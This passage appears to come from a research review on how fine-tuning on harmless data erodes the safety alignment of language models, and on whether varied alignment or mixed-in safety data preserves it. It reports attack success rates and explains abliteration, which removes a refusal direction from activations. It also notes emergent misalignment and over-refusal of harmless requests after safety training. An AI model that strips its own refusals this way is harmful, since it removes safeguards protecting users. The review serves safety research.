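*GR-SAP* fine-tuned four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five harmless tasks: school mathematics, competition mathematics, sentence completion, identifying what a pronoun refers to, and medical exam questions. A judge model then rated their answers to harmful requests from four public test sets. Averaged over the five tasks, 0.95% of answers were unsafe for OLMo 2, 6.3% for Llama 3, 16.4% for Qwen 2.5 and 45.5% for Mistral. The choice of task mattered much less than the choice of model. For example, 4.8% of Llama 3's answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on the medical questions and 9.2% after school mathematics.

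These are final scores from models that started at different levels, so they don't show how much safety each model lost. A training curve for Llama 3 does show the change over time. On one of the test sets, its share of unsafe answers rose from 10.5% to 21.5% during the first 3,000 steps of training on school mathematics, then only to 22.9% by step 7,000. The curvature account predicts that safety falls slowly at first and then steeply. The slow start could have happened within the first 3,000 steps, but safety did not fall steeply between steps 3,000 and 7,000.

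Smaller models can lose very little alignment in later fine-tuning. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) adapted three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance. Among the models with safety training, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma 2 2B on healthcare data.

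Comparisons of released medical models also give mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, gave Qwen3 8B a score of 5.60 and a medical model built from it 4.50. At 32 billion parameters the scores were 6.40 and 4.85, so the larger model lost more. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that one family of medical models was consistently safer than the models it came from, while three others were less safe. The developers of these models used different data and training recipes, so these comparisons cannot show which feature of the medical data made the difference.

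### How much of the measured loss is real

Most of these figures come from automatic judges, and fine-tuning can change both how harmful a model's answers are and how a judge rates them. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) compared one judge with human judgments. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. The share of Korean answers to harmful requests that the judge flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The English rate did not detectably change, so testing only in English would have missed the increase.

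Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from before and after fine-tuning, without knowing which were which. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the automatic judge's 14.1 for the same training run. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the judge flagged also rose by 5.5 points, so the judge was probably reacting in part to a change in style. An author who had read the Korean answers, also without knowing their origin, had not detected a rise. The loss of safety in this model seems real, but perhaps only half as large as the automatic score indicates.

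Searching for stock phrases can miscount refusals. Paramkusham found that an earlier version of the scoring script missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which inflated the apparent harmfulness of Llama 3.2 1B several times over and created a false "safety collapse". Even with sound scoring, a single run is weak evidence. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the safety scores of fine-tuned models vary substantially with seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up.

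Nikkumbh and colleagues also tested whether any change to the weights would do the same damage. They replaced the fine-tuning update with random updates of equal size in every part of the model, and the Korean rate changed by only +0.3 and −0.3 points. This fits the curvature account's first condition, that alignment is sensitive to only a few directions in weight space, and harmless training evidently moved the weights in such a direction.

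### The effect of the training objective

The same data can weaken alignment by different amounts depending on the training method. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics and coding, with rewards based on automatically checkable answers, left refusals intact. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of training Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity.

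Two of the six methods were SFT and DPO. A third, conditional fine-tuning, puts a control marker such as "safe" before each prompt, both during and after training. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the SFT loss with a term that favours preferred responses over rejected ones. The last method penalises departures from the original model's predictions. The team tested the resulting models with harmful requests disguised in five well-known ways.

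They conclude that the methods barely differed after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training but diverged sharply from about 200,000, with SFT and DPO becoming the most vulnerable and ORPO the least. Their averages over all training lengths support only part of this. On school mathematics, ORPO had the lowest share of successful attacks, at 6.8%, but plain SFT came next at 8.5%, and the method with the penalty was worst at 11.5%. On each of the other subjects, all six methods were within 1.6 points of one another, and each figure had a margin of error of about 1.8 points. An average can hide a difference that appears late in training, and the curves for mathematics do show one, so the claim is best supported for long training on mathematics.

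ORPO's result may also be due to the data. The rejected responses used for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, so both methods received safety information that SFT did not. That information was not enough by itself, since DPO did about as badly as SFT. At the longest training length, 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO solved fewer mathematics problems than the one trained with inoculation prompting (60.0% compared with 73.5%). Attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting.

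The same models answered a questionnaire on narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic attitudes. Their answers changed little until training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, when SFT moved them furthest towards those attitudes. Models trained with ORPO or the penalty method showed no measurable change. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that narrow training data can cause such drift even when every example is correct. But they did not train a model for as long on a broad mixture, so the length of training could have caused the drift instead.

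### Decisions that are hard to shift

Later training does not always overwrite earlier behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B kept more of its earlier moderation decisions after Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned it towards a stricter hate-speech policy than after a plain instruction. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern for both topics and both directions of change. The difference was largest for the stricter hate-speech policy, where it kept 42% of its earlier decisions after the instruction and 88% after fine-tuning. If inertia explains this, some behaviour is very durable.

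A breakdown of the Llama result suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the high survival rate mostly reflects harmless posts. The test for a stricter policy used all 127 posts that the model had originally allowed, including posts that the new policy did not prohibit. The published rates imply that the dataset labels 99 of them as neither hateful nor offensive. The fine-tuned model still allowed about 94 of these, which looks like a correct application of a policy against slurs and offensive language. It changed its decision on 22 of the other 28, so fine-tuning seems to have shifted most of the decisions that it should have shifted.

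A lopsided training set could easily explain some of the medical results. Barreto and colleagues planned to use 1,500 training examples for each policy, but found only 527 suitable medical claims for the more permissive one. Most of those were labeled "remove", although the policy was meant to make the model allow more. After this training, Llama kept 67% of its earlier decisions to remove a claim, compared with 31% after an instruction alone.

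Their analysis of individual training examples is more relevant to variety. They used TRAK, which estimates from gradients how much each training example influenced a given answer. In six of the eight fine-tuning conditions, these estimates separated the decisions that survived from those that changed with an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The surviving decisions were those the new examples had influenced least. Later training may therefore mainly change behaviour on cases related to its examples. If so, a more varied dataset would affect a wider range of the model's behaviour, which could help or harm alignment depending on what the examples teach.

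### Features of the later data

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues looked for features of fine-tuning datasets that are associated with a loss of safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on six datasets, stopping each run at the same training loss. They then attacked the models with three automated methods for finding prompts that bypass refusals. Averaged over the three methods, 18.8% of attacks on the original model succeeded.

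| Later data | Examples | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 20.4% |
| Law | 500 | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% |
| Harmful set 1 | 4,948 | 42.5% |
| Harmful set 2 | 4,994 | 61.7% |

The team correlated the attack rates with 13 features of the data, including lexical variety, which they measured by type-token ratio (the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words). Attacks succeeded more often when the prompts were more varied (a rank correlation of 0.61) and less often when the responses were more varied (−0.71). They also succeeded more often when the prompts or responses were more toxic and when the responses were longer. Taken at face value, these correlations suggest that varied prompts in the later data weaken alignment, while varied responses help preserve it.

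Six datasets are far too few to establish this. The two harmful sets account for nearly all the variation in attack rates, so any feature they share will correlate with vulnerability. The four harmless sets differ by less than two points. The rates move in steps of about 1.25 points, which suggests a test of 80 prompts, so some differences amount to one or two prompts.

The reported p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. They are consistent with a calculation that used 18 data points, one for each combination of dataset and attack method, but each feature takes only six different values. With six independent points, a correlation of 0.61 would have a p-value of about 0.2, and one of 0.71 about 0.1. Among 13 features, a few correlations of that size would be unsurprising even if none of the features mattered.

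The effects of the features are also hard to separate. The correlation for response variety (−0.714) is the opposite of the one for response length (+0.714), as it would be if ranking the datasets by variety reversed their ranking by length. Such a reversal would be expected, because words repeat more in longer texts, which lowers the type-token ratio. These data therefore cannot separate an effect of varied responses from an effect of short ones. Pandey and colleagues also ran a causal mediation analysis, which divides each feature's effect into a part that works through changes in the model's internal representations and a part that does not. The analysis assumes that the feature is a cause, so it cannot make up for the small number of datasets.

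A better approach is to compare subsets of one dataset. *DataShield* (2026) describes a filter that scores harmless examples by how far they push the model's internal representations towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples became safer than they were before fine-tuning. In most of the settings tested, training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples reduced safety more than training on examples picked by rival methods. Equal numbers of harmless examples can therefore have opposite effects on safety. However, the filter selects examples by risk, so the low-risk examples could be more or less varied than the high-risk ones.

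Nikkumbh and colleagues tested one kind of variety more directly by changing the number of languages. They replaced the Korean training examples with more English and Chinese ones, keeping the dataset nearly the same size. The flagged rate for Korean answers still reached about 18%, the same as with all three languages. In another run, they trained the model only to summarise news articles in one sentence, a much narrower task than following general instructions. The Korean rate rose by only 4.5 points, compared with 12.7 for general instructions. This suggests the opposite of what Hsiung and colleagues reported, that homogeneous later data is more damaging. However, this run is not a clean test of narrowness either, because it also used a third fewer examples and taught the model to give very short answers.

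### Mixing safety examples into the later data

Whoever controls the later training can add examples of safe behaviour to it. Qi and colleagues (2023) did this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. The share of answers with the worst rating was 31.8% without safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The examples lowered the rate, but it stayed well above the original model's 5.5%, and adding more than 250 made little difference.

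Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested safety examples that cover many categories of harm and safety examples in which the model refuses. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus a small number of safety examples from an existing collection of 2,483. That collection also contains safe answers that are not refusals, and some answers to harmless requests. An automatic scorer rated the resulting models' answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4. The model trained without safety examples averaged 2.37.

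| Choice of safety examples | 50 added | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Balanced across harm categories | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Balanced, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

For a given number of examples, the first two rows differ only in category variety. Greater variety made almost no difference at 50 or 100 examples, lowered the score by 0.16 at 150, and made little or no difference at 350 or more. The second and third rows differ only in refusals. Moving from the second row to the third lowered the score by 0.23 at 100 examples and by 0.13 at 150. Category variety therefore has a small effect of its own, and the choice of response type matters at least as much when there are very few examples.

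Pham and colleagues compared refusals with other types of safe response. Refusals picked at random did best at 50 examples, and in a supplementary test with a second safety collection, a refusals-only set beat a mix of safe responses at every size. Neither test compared these refusals with refusals balanced across categories, so it is unclear how much category variety adds once all the examples are refusals. A random sample from a broad collection is also already fairly varied, so the experiment compares balanced coverage with ordinary coverage. A set drawn from only one or two categories might have done much worse.

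The paper's headline result is a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% with 0.05% extra data, but the 41% matches a run with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. That reduction is measured against adding no safety data, and 100 random examples already gave a 22% reduction. The 41% comes from a single run of a method that chose refusals by their similarity to examples of each harm category. The same method scored slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100.

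The main experiments may also show more about how well the added examples teach safety than how well they preserve it, because they apparently used the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no alignment training to lose. Other tests used models that had been through alignment training. With 100 added examples, Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.70 with balanced refusals and 0.83 with random examples, while Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored 0.97 and 1.09. These tests changed category balance and response type together, so they don't isolate the effect of either. Adding more safety data also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

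### Regenerating the original alignment data

Developers rarely publish their alignment data, so *GR-SAP* has the model generate similar data. The model writes requests in chosen areas of safety and answers them. Filters remove odd, duplicate and off-topic requests, and a separate judge model identifies unsafe answers, which are rewritten to be safe. The resulting examples make up 10% of the later training data. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on the five tasks with different safety data mixed in.

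| Safety data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis (public) | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| The model's own, revised | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

The model's own data worked well for all four models. For OLMo 2, the only one with published alignment data, it did about as well as the original data, which gave 0.60%. Adding BeaverTails, a large dataset covering 14 categories of harm, made three of the models much less safe than adding nothing. The team blames low-quality or noisy examples, which the dataset's broad coverage did not offset.

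The number of safety examples in the mix stayed the same across the filtering steps, which makes it easier to see the effect of variety. For Llama 3, the share of unsafe answers was 5.7% before near-duplicates were removed and 6.2% afterwards. Discarding the requests the model had answered unsafely lowered it to 5.0%, while keeping them and rewriting the answers lowered it to 0.6%. Removing duplicates should have made the data more varied, but it did not help. The large drop came from training the model on safe answers to requests it had previously answered unsafely.

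The theory behind the method gives an upper bound on the loss of safety. The bound shrinks as the share of safety data grows and as that data comes to resemble the original alignment data. Variety is not a separate factor in the bound, so varied examples should help only to the extent that the originals were varied too. The recreated data did resemble OLMo 2's original data more than the public sets did. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.46 for requests and 0.65 for responses, while the public sets averaged 0.29 and 0.24. But the bound is a poor guide to how much safety data to use, because the actual loss can grow while staying below a shrinking bound. When the share of safety data rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's unsafe answers on one test set rose from 0.9% to 8.1% after training on school mathematics.

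Other attempts at mixing have had uneven results. When Paramkusham mixed general-purpose preferred responses from a public dataset into the domain training, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Nikkumbh and colleagues used only 47 examples, all of them the original model's own refusals, each repeated five times. This reduced the rise in flagged Korean answers more than a specialised training method did, although the model also refused more harmless requests. A small, repetitive set can evidently work when its examples suit the model.

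### When general safety data does not help

Safety examples usually show a model how to handle openly harmful requests, and they may do nothing to prevent other kinds of failure. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues found this in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), where they trained models on advice that was right in one setting and tested them in another where the same advice would be wrong. In one case, the training examples encouraged researchers to keep and share their data, and the test questions concerned mobile app users' personal data. In the second, the training examples covered sex-based selection in animal breeding, and the test questions covered fairness between men and women. In the third, the models were trained on factual accounts of dangerous acts and tested on questions about people's physical safety.

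For each pair, the team fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on about 1,000 examples. A judge model had screened out the few examples that were misaligned in their own setting. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51% on the fairness questions, and from at most 2.4% to 12–31% on privacy. The effect on physical safety was smaller, especially for the Llama models, which already did badly there.

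The damage was mostly confined to the matching test. On a standard set of questions for emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time, so a general safety check would probably have missed the problem. Some scores improved. Llama 3 8B gave misaligned answers to 20.9% of the physical safety questions before fine-tuning, and to about half as many after training on the breeding or research-data examples.

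Bakman and colleagues then tried to prevent the privacy failure by mixing in general safety data. They added 500 to 4,000 safe answers from a public dataset that covers 19 categories of harm. Even 4,000 answers, four times the size of the original training set, did not reliably reduce the misalignment. The collection of 2,483 safety examples that Pham and colleagues had drawn on did not solve the problem either. By contrast, about 50 good answers to privacy questions like those in the test brought misalignment back to its original level.

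This result is compatible with the successes of mixed-in safety data, because those experiments measured answers to harmful requests, while here the questions were ordinary and the model misjudged the context. But it does limit what variety across harm categories can achieve, since a dataset can cover 19 kinds of harm and still contain nothing about the setting where the model will go wrong. A developer who knew the vulnerable setting could fix the problem with a few dozen examples, but it is hard to identify that setting in advance.

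The team thinks the model represents the two kinds of question similarly, so training that changes its response to one also changes its response to the other. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary is only part of the cause. To test the explanation more directly, the team subtracted the average representation of the test questions from the model's activations during fine-tuning. In most cases this substantially reduced the misalignment, and the model still learned most of what it was trained to do.

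The last experiment comes closest to comparing narrow and varied later data. The team trained one set of models on 391 harmless Dolly questions that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid to reduce the risk of a flat tyre. They trained another set on 391 Dolly examples picked at random, which were presumably more varied. The models trained on the choosing questions became more willing to make unfair choices between groups of people, for instance when asked which job applicants to avoid. But the researchers had picked the narrow set because its behaviour would be wrong in the test, so the result may depend more on what the examples had in common than on how little they varied.

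## Controlled experiments that vary the alignment data

The most direct way to test whether diverse data makes alignment last longer is to align copies of one model on different data, train every copy further in the same way, and compare how much alignment remains. Huang and colleagues did this with four sets of answers to the same prompts and found that alignment eroded more slowly when the answers were more varied. Hsiung and colleagues instead varied how closely the alignment examples resembled the later task. Other researchers have varied the wording or length of refusals, but they tested the models by editing activations or weights rather than by training them further.

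### Four sets of answers to the same prompts

Huang and colleagues first trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on general instructions from Alpaca so that the models would answer questions. They then did alignment training with HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had built for their 2023 experiments, paired with one of four sets of safe answers.

| Dataset, from least to most varied | Answers |
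|---|---|
| Fixed template | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" every time |
| Diversified template | One of ten short refusals, picked at random |
| Standard | Safe answers that Qwen3 8B wrote for each request |
| Style-diversified | Qwen3 8B's rewrites of the standard answers in ten styles, such as playful, poetic and technical |

The team then trained each aligned model further, either on unsafe answers to the same requests or on Alpaca, which has little to do with safety. Every stage used SFT on all the weights with a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They ran each condition with three random seeds and had a judge model, ShieldGemma 9B, rate the answers to the HEx-PHI requests as training went on.

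Models aligned on more varied answers had higher safety scores before any later training. Starting from the same score, models aligned on narrower answers lost safety faster during later training. Both results held for both models tested, and the faster loss held for both kinds of later data. The results are published only as curves, which show the direction of the effect but not its precise size.

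The higher starting scores do not obviously follow from the theory, since in its simplest case a narrow model both gains and loses alignment faster. Huang and colleagues attribute the narrow models' lower scores to a stronger rebound during alignment training. The models may also have learned Qwen3's safe answers more easily than a one-line refusal because they had just been trained on Alpaca and already tended to write full answers.

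### What else differed between the four datasets

Replacing the ten templates with ordinary safe answers changes much more than variety. The templates are about ten words long and fit any request. Qwen3's answers are probably much longer and address the specific request, so they give the model more text and more information about why each request is harmful. They may also train safe behaviour deeper into the response, which should help under the shallow alignment account even if every answer had the same style.

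Going from one template to ten is a cleaner comparison, since length and content hardly change. But many of the ten refusals open in similar ways. Six begin with "I" (as in "I'm sorry" or "I apologize") and two with "Sorry". In the worked example from the theory, a model that used these openings in the same proportions would lose alignment only about 2.2 times as slowly as a model with one refusal, rather than seven times as slowly. The comparison between ordinary and restyled answers keeps most of the content the same, but if the restyled set contained every answer in all ten styles, it also had ten times as many examples.

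Huang and colleagues used Alpaca in one condition because data unrelated to safety should do little by itself to make the models less safe, so any loss of safety would come mainly from the rebound. But the models had already trained on Alpaca just before alignment, so returning to it may have pulled them back towards their earlier state more strongly than new material would have.

The test requests were also used in alignment training, so the experiment measures how long a model keeps refusing requests it was trained on. It did not test whether refusals of unfamiliar requests last as long. It also did not test the effect of prompt diversity, because every dataset had the same prompts. The team could not measure the two forces in models of this size, so the curves would also fit any other mechanism that makes narrow alignment fragile.

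Variety can also make alignment training harder. In early attempts at a related experiment, Huang and colleagues used safe answers that people had written for BeaverTails. These answers varied in style and quality, and the base models learned them poorly and had inconsistent safety scores. The team replaced them with answers from Qwen3 8B. The most varied answers in the four-dataset experiment also came from this one model, so they provided the benefit of variety without the uneven quality that often accompanies it.

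*Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which examines why harmless fine-tuning misaligns models, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of variety. Its two training sets of refusals contained 1 and 154 distinct responses, while the comparison set of ordinary answers contained 1,000. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the variety of the responses or from whether they were refusals. Training on the refusals also made models refuse indiscriminately, which produces excellent safety scores even if the models can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The paper recommends writing varied refusals for every example in future tests.

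### Relearning lost alignment

In their relearning experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models on 8,192 safe answers for 128 to 1,024 steps, then on unsafe answers until the safety score was within half a percentage point of its level before alignment. To find that point, they tested every 128 steps at first and then every step. Finally, they trained the models on the safe answers again.

All the models restarted from nearly the same safety score, so those with more initial alignment training must have relearned faster because of something the score does not capture. One plausible explanation is that these models still gave higher probability to the original safe answers, even after they had lost their safe behavior.

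The same thing happened with film reviews, whether the models first learned to write positive or negative ones, and with emergent misalignment. In the misalignment runs, the team reversed the order by training models on bad advice first, correcting them with good advice, and then returning to the bad advice. A few steps of this last stage brought the misaligned behaviour back. A repaired model may therefore be easier to misalign than one that was never misaligned.

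These experiments varied the length of the first round of training but kept data diversity the same, so they do not show whether more diverse alignment data leaves a stronger trace. The final stage also reused the original dataset, so faster relearning could mean that the model had retained those particular examples. A test with new requests and new safe answers would show how general the effect is.

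### Alignment data chosen by similarity to the later task

Hsiung and colleagues worked with Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. Their alignment data combined the 7,774 harmful requests in BeaverTails, answered by Llama 2 7B Chat, with 52,000 general conversations. For each later task, they used a model's final-layer activations to represent every alignment example and every task example as a vector. They then selected the 5,000 alignment examples with the highest average similarity to the task, the 5,000 with the lowest, or 5,000 at random. For all but the Qwen3 model, they also did this with 1,000 examples.

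Two of the four later tasks were sets of 100 requests, one of harmless requests for lists, such as three tips for staying healthy, and one of harmful requests with harmful answers. The other two were Alpaca and SAMSum, a collection of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the harmfulness scores for the Llama 2 models with the full alignment set and with subsets of 5,000.

| Model and later data | Full set | High similarity | Random | Low similarity |
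|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before later training | 3.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B, lists | 69.7% | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| 7B, harmful examples | 64.0% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| 7B, Alpaca | 32.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 29.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, before later training | 9.0% | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| 13B, lists | 67.7% | 70.3% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| 13B, harmful examples | 73.3% | 80.7% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
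| 13B, Alpaca | 38.0% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 53.3% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

Without any added defence, the low-similarity model ended safer than the high-similarity model in 35 of 36 comparisons across all five models and both subset sizes. The exception is the 7B model trained on harmful examples, where the low-similarity subset of 5,000 did worse (69.7% against 67.0%). The 2025 preprint and the version published at the ACL conference in 2026 have the same Llama 2 figures, including this exception, but the text of both versions describes the advantage of low similarity as consistent.

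Most of the individual gaps are small. The scores move in steps of a third of a point, which implies 300 test prompts, so a gap of three points is nine answers. The tables give one figure per condition with no margin of error, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that scores can vary between similar runs. Any one of these gaps could be noise, but noise alone would almost never produce gaps in the same direction 35 times out of 36.

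The high-similarity and low-similarity subsets of 5,000 examples also overlap. They are the top and bottom 5,000 of 7,774 examples, so they must share 2,226, or about 45% of each subset. The 1,000-example subsets do not overlap, and some gaps are wider. The largest is for Gemma 2 2B on SAMSum, where the high-similarity model scored 88.3% and the low-similarity model 68.3%.

Low similarity also helped when Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples to the later data. After aligning the 7B model on a 5,000-example subset, they fine-tuned it on Alpaca plus 3% safety examples. The harmfulness score was 27.7% for high similarity, 23.0% for random and 17.3% for low similarity. The exception disappeared when they added safety examples to the 100 harmful ones, where the score was 46.7% for high similarity and 40.7% for low.

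### How much of the gap comes from later training

Hsiung and colleagues emphasise the 13B result on SAMSum, where the high-similarity models scored 10.3 points worse than the low-similarity models after later training. But the high-similarity models were already 6.3 points worse on average before that training. Training on SAMSum raised the harmfulness score by about 63.7 points for high similarity and 59.7 for low similarity, so the difference in erosion was four points.

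The overall pattern is much weaker when measured by erosion. The high-similarity model lost more safety in 21 of the 36 comparisons, the low-similarity model lost more in 14, and one was a tie. This count is approximate because the published starting scores for both models are averages over the four tasks. Erosion also makes models that started less safe look better. Even so, the figures better support the claim that low-similarity data produces a safer final model than the claim that it slows the loss of safety.

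The 7B models give a fairer test of durability because they started out almost equally safe. Among them, the high-similarity models lost more safety in six of the eight comparisons, with one tie. The ACL version also reports scores for the three 7B models aligned on 1,000 examples as they were trained on the harmful examples. All three began at about 21% or 22%. After five steps, the score was 73.3% for the high-similarity subset and 70.3% for both the random and low-similarity subsets. After 15 steps, it was 83.3% for high similarity, 80.0% for random and 78.0% for low similarity.

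The full run should have lasted 25 steps, since it made five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20. The main results for this condition are 76.7%, 76.3% and 76.3%, so if both sets of figures come from the same run, the differences had shrunk to at most 0.4 percentage points by the end. Five steps removed most of the alignment for every subset.

### The effect of dataset size

The number of alignment examples had a larger effect than their similarity to the task. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the 7B model scored 48.7% with 1,000 random alignment examples, 36.7% with 5,000 and 29.7% with the full set. But much of this difference also existed before fine-tuning, which raised the score by 26 to 30 points at every size. More alignment data made the model safer without clearly making its safety more durable.

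One result for Gemma 2 9B shows a strong opposite effect, with the models aligned on more data ending up less safe. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the models aligned on 1,000 examples scored between 48.7% and 54.0%, while those aligned on 5,000 or more scored between 85.3% and 89.7%. Ji and colleagues had also seen this pattern. The other models in this experiment do not show such a large reversal, so it could be peculiar to these runs.

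Later data can also make an unaligned model safer. Harmfulness in the 13B model that received no safety examples fell from 71.0% to 49.7% after training on Alpaca, slightly below that of the model aligned on 5,000 high-similarity examples (52.8%). Alpaca may therefore move models towards a typical level of harmfulness, whatever their starting point. If so, part of the apparent erosion of alignment is the model learning to respond as the people who built Alpaca, or the model that wrote its answers, would.

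### Why low similarity is not the same as diversity

Diversity describes the variation within one dataset, while similarity is a relation between two datasets. For example, 1,000 nearly identical refusals to requests about fraud would have very little diversity. They could be quite unlike a later dataset of chat summaries, but might closely resemble one of questions about banking. Changing the later dataset therefore changes the similarity without changing the diversity of the alignment data.

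Hsiung and colleagues report that the high-similarity examples all had about the same similarity to the task, while the low-similarity examples covered a wider range. This only weakly suggests that the low-similarity subsets were more varied, because examples that are equally similar to the task can differ from one another in every other respect.

The random subsets offer a rough check on whether broad topic coverage makes alignment durable. If it does, they should have done best, because a random sample roughly preserves the full collection's mix of topics, whereas choosing by similarity probably favours some topics over others. But the low-similarity model ended safer than the random one in 34 of 36 comparisons, and the random model ended less safe than the high-similarity one in seven, six of them on Alpaca. Low-similarity examples could still be the most varied by a distance-based measure,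 since unusual examples tend to lie far from one another. Computing each subset's diversity would show which explanation is right.

Hsiung and colleagues propose a different mechanism. If the alignment data and the later data activate the same internal pathways, later training will change the weights that safe behaviour depends on. Bakman and colleagues found that about 50 safety examples very close to the vulnerable setting prevented misalignment. This is compatible with the proposed mechanism because those examples were part of the later training itself, so they pushed the shared weights back towards good behaviour while the other data pushed them away.

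Even if the mechanism is right, it is of limited use to a developer who releases one model for everybody, because no dataset can differ from every possible later task. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies offering fine-tuning could keep several aligned models and pick the one whose alignment data is least similar to the customer's data. They also recommend keeping alignment data private, so that an attacker cannot design fine-tuning data to resemble it.

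### Homogeneous later data

Before these experiments, Hsiung and colleagues tested whether later training on narrow, harmless data damages alignment more than later training on other harmless data. They used k-means, a method that groups nearby points, to sort Alpaca's examples into 20 clusters by their internal representations in Llama 2 7B Chat. They picked a cluster of requests for lists and trained the model on 100 random examples from it. The model's harmfulness score rose from 0% to 56.3%.

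For comparison, training the model on 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for their resemblance to harmful data gave a score of 40.7%. With Dolly, the scores were 68.7% for the cluster and 52.3% for the examples selected for this resemblance. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 75.0%. A small, homogeneous set of harmless examples can therefore do nearly as much damage as harmful ones.

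It is less certain that homogeneity was the cause. The team considered whether lists are a particularly damaging format or whether any group of very similar examples would do the same. Separating these explanations would require training on a cluster without lists, such as mathematics or coding, but the chosen clusters consisted mainly of list requests. The team also did not compare them with 100 random Alpaca examples, the natural varied set. The selected Alpaca examples were mostly lists too, so the experiment compares one fairly homogeneous set with another.

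This may explain why Nikkumbh and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a model only to summarise news articles. Summaries are narrow data, but they aren't lists. If the list format causes most of the damage, the two results are compatible, and neither shows much about the effect of narrow data.

### Refusals that begin in different ways

Some methods remove refusals without any training. One of them, often called abliteration, relies on the finding that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses. An attacker runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is the refusal direction ρ. The attacker then removes the component along this direction from each activation h:

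$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot\hat\rho)\,\hat\rho,\qquad \hat\rho=\rho/\lVert\rho\rVert.$$

Removing a few directions from a model's activations makes it answer many of the requests it used to refuse. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, asked whether refusals depend on so few directions because nearly all of them start with the same words. When supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to begin with token r, the gradient at the last layer contains the vector that the model uses to produce r. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes the activations in much the same direction. Varied openings would push them in a wider range of directions.

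Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix M,

$$\mathrm{sr}(M)=\frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2},$$

which divides the total squared size of the matrix by its squared size in the strongest direction. It equals 1 if all the rows lie along one line. For the matrix that records the first token of each training refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. Sixteen equally common openings give 16, while the ten templates of Huang and colleagues would give only about 1.7, because six of them begin with "I".

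The main experiment used OLMo 2 1B Instruct and 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model did not initially refuse. Labunets trained separate copies to refuse these questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Training stopped when a copy first refused at least 60% of the questions, so the copies had similar refusal rates before the refusal direction was removed. Removing it reduced refusals less in copies trained with more openings, and the activations behind those copies' refusals had a higher stable rank.

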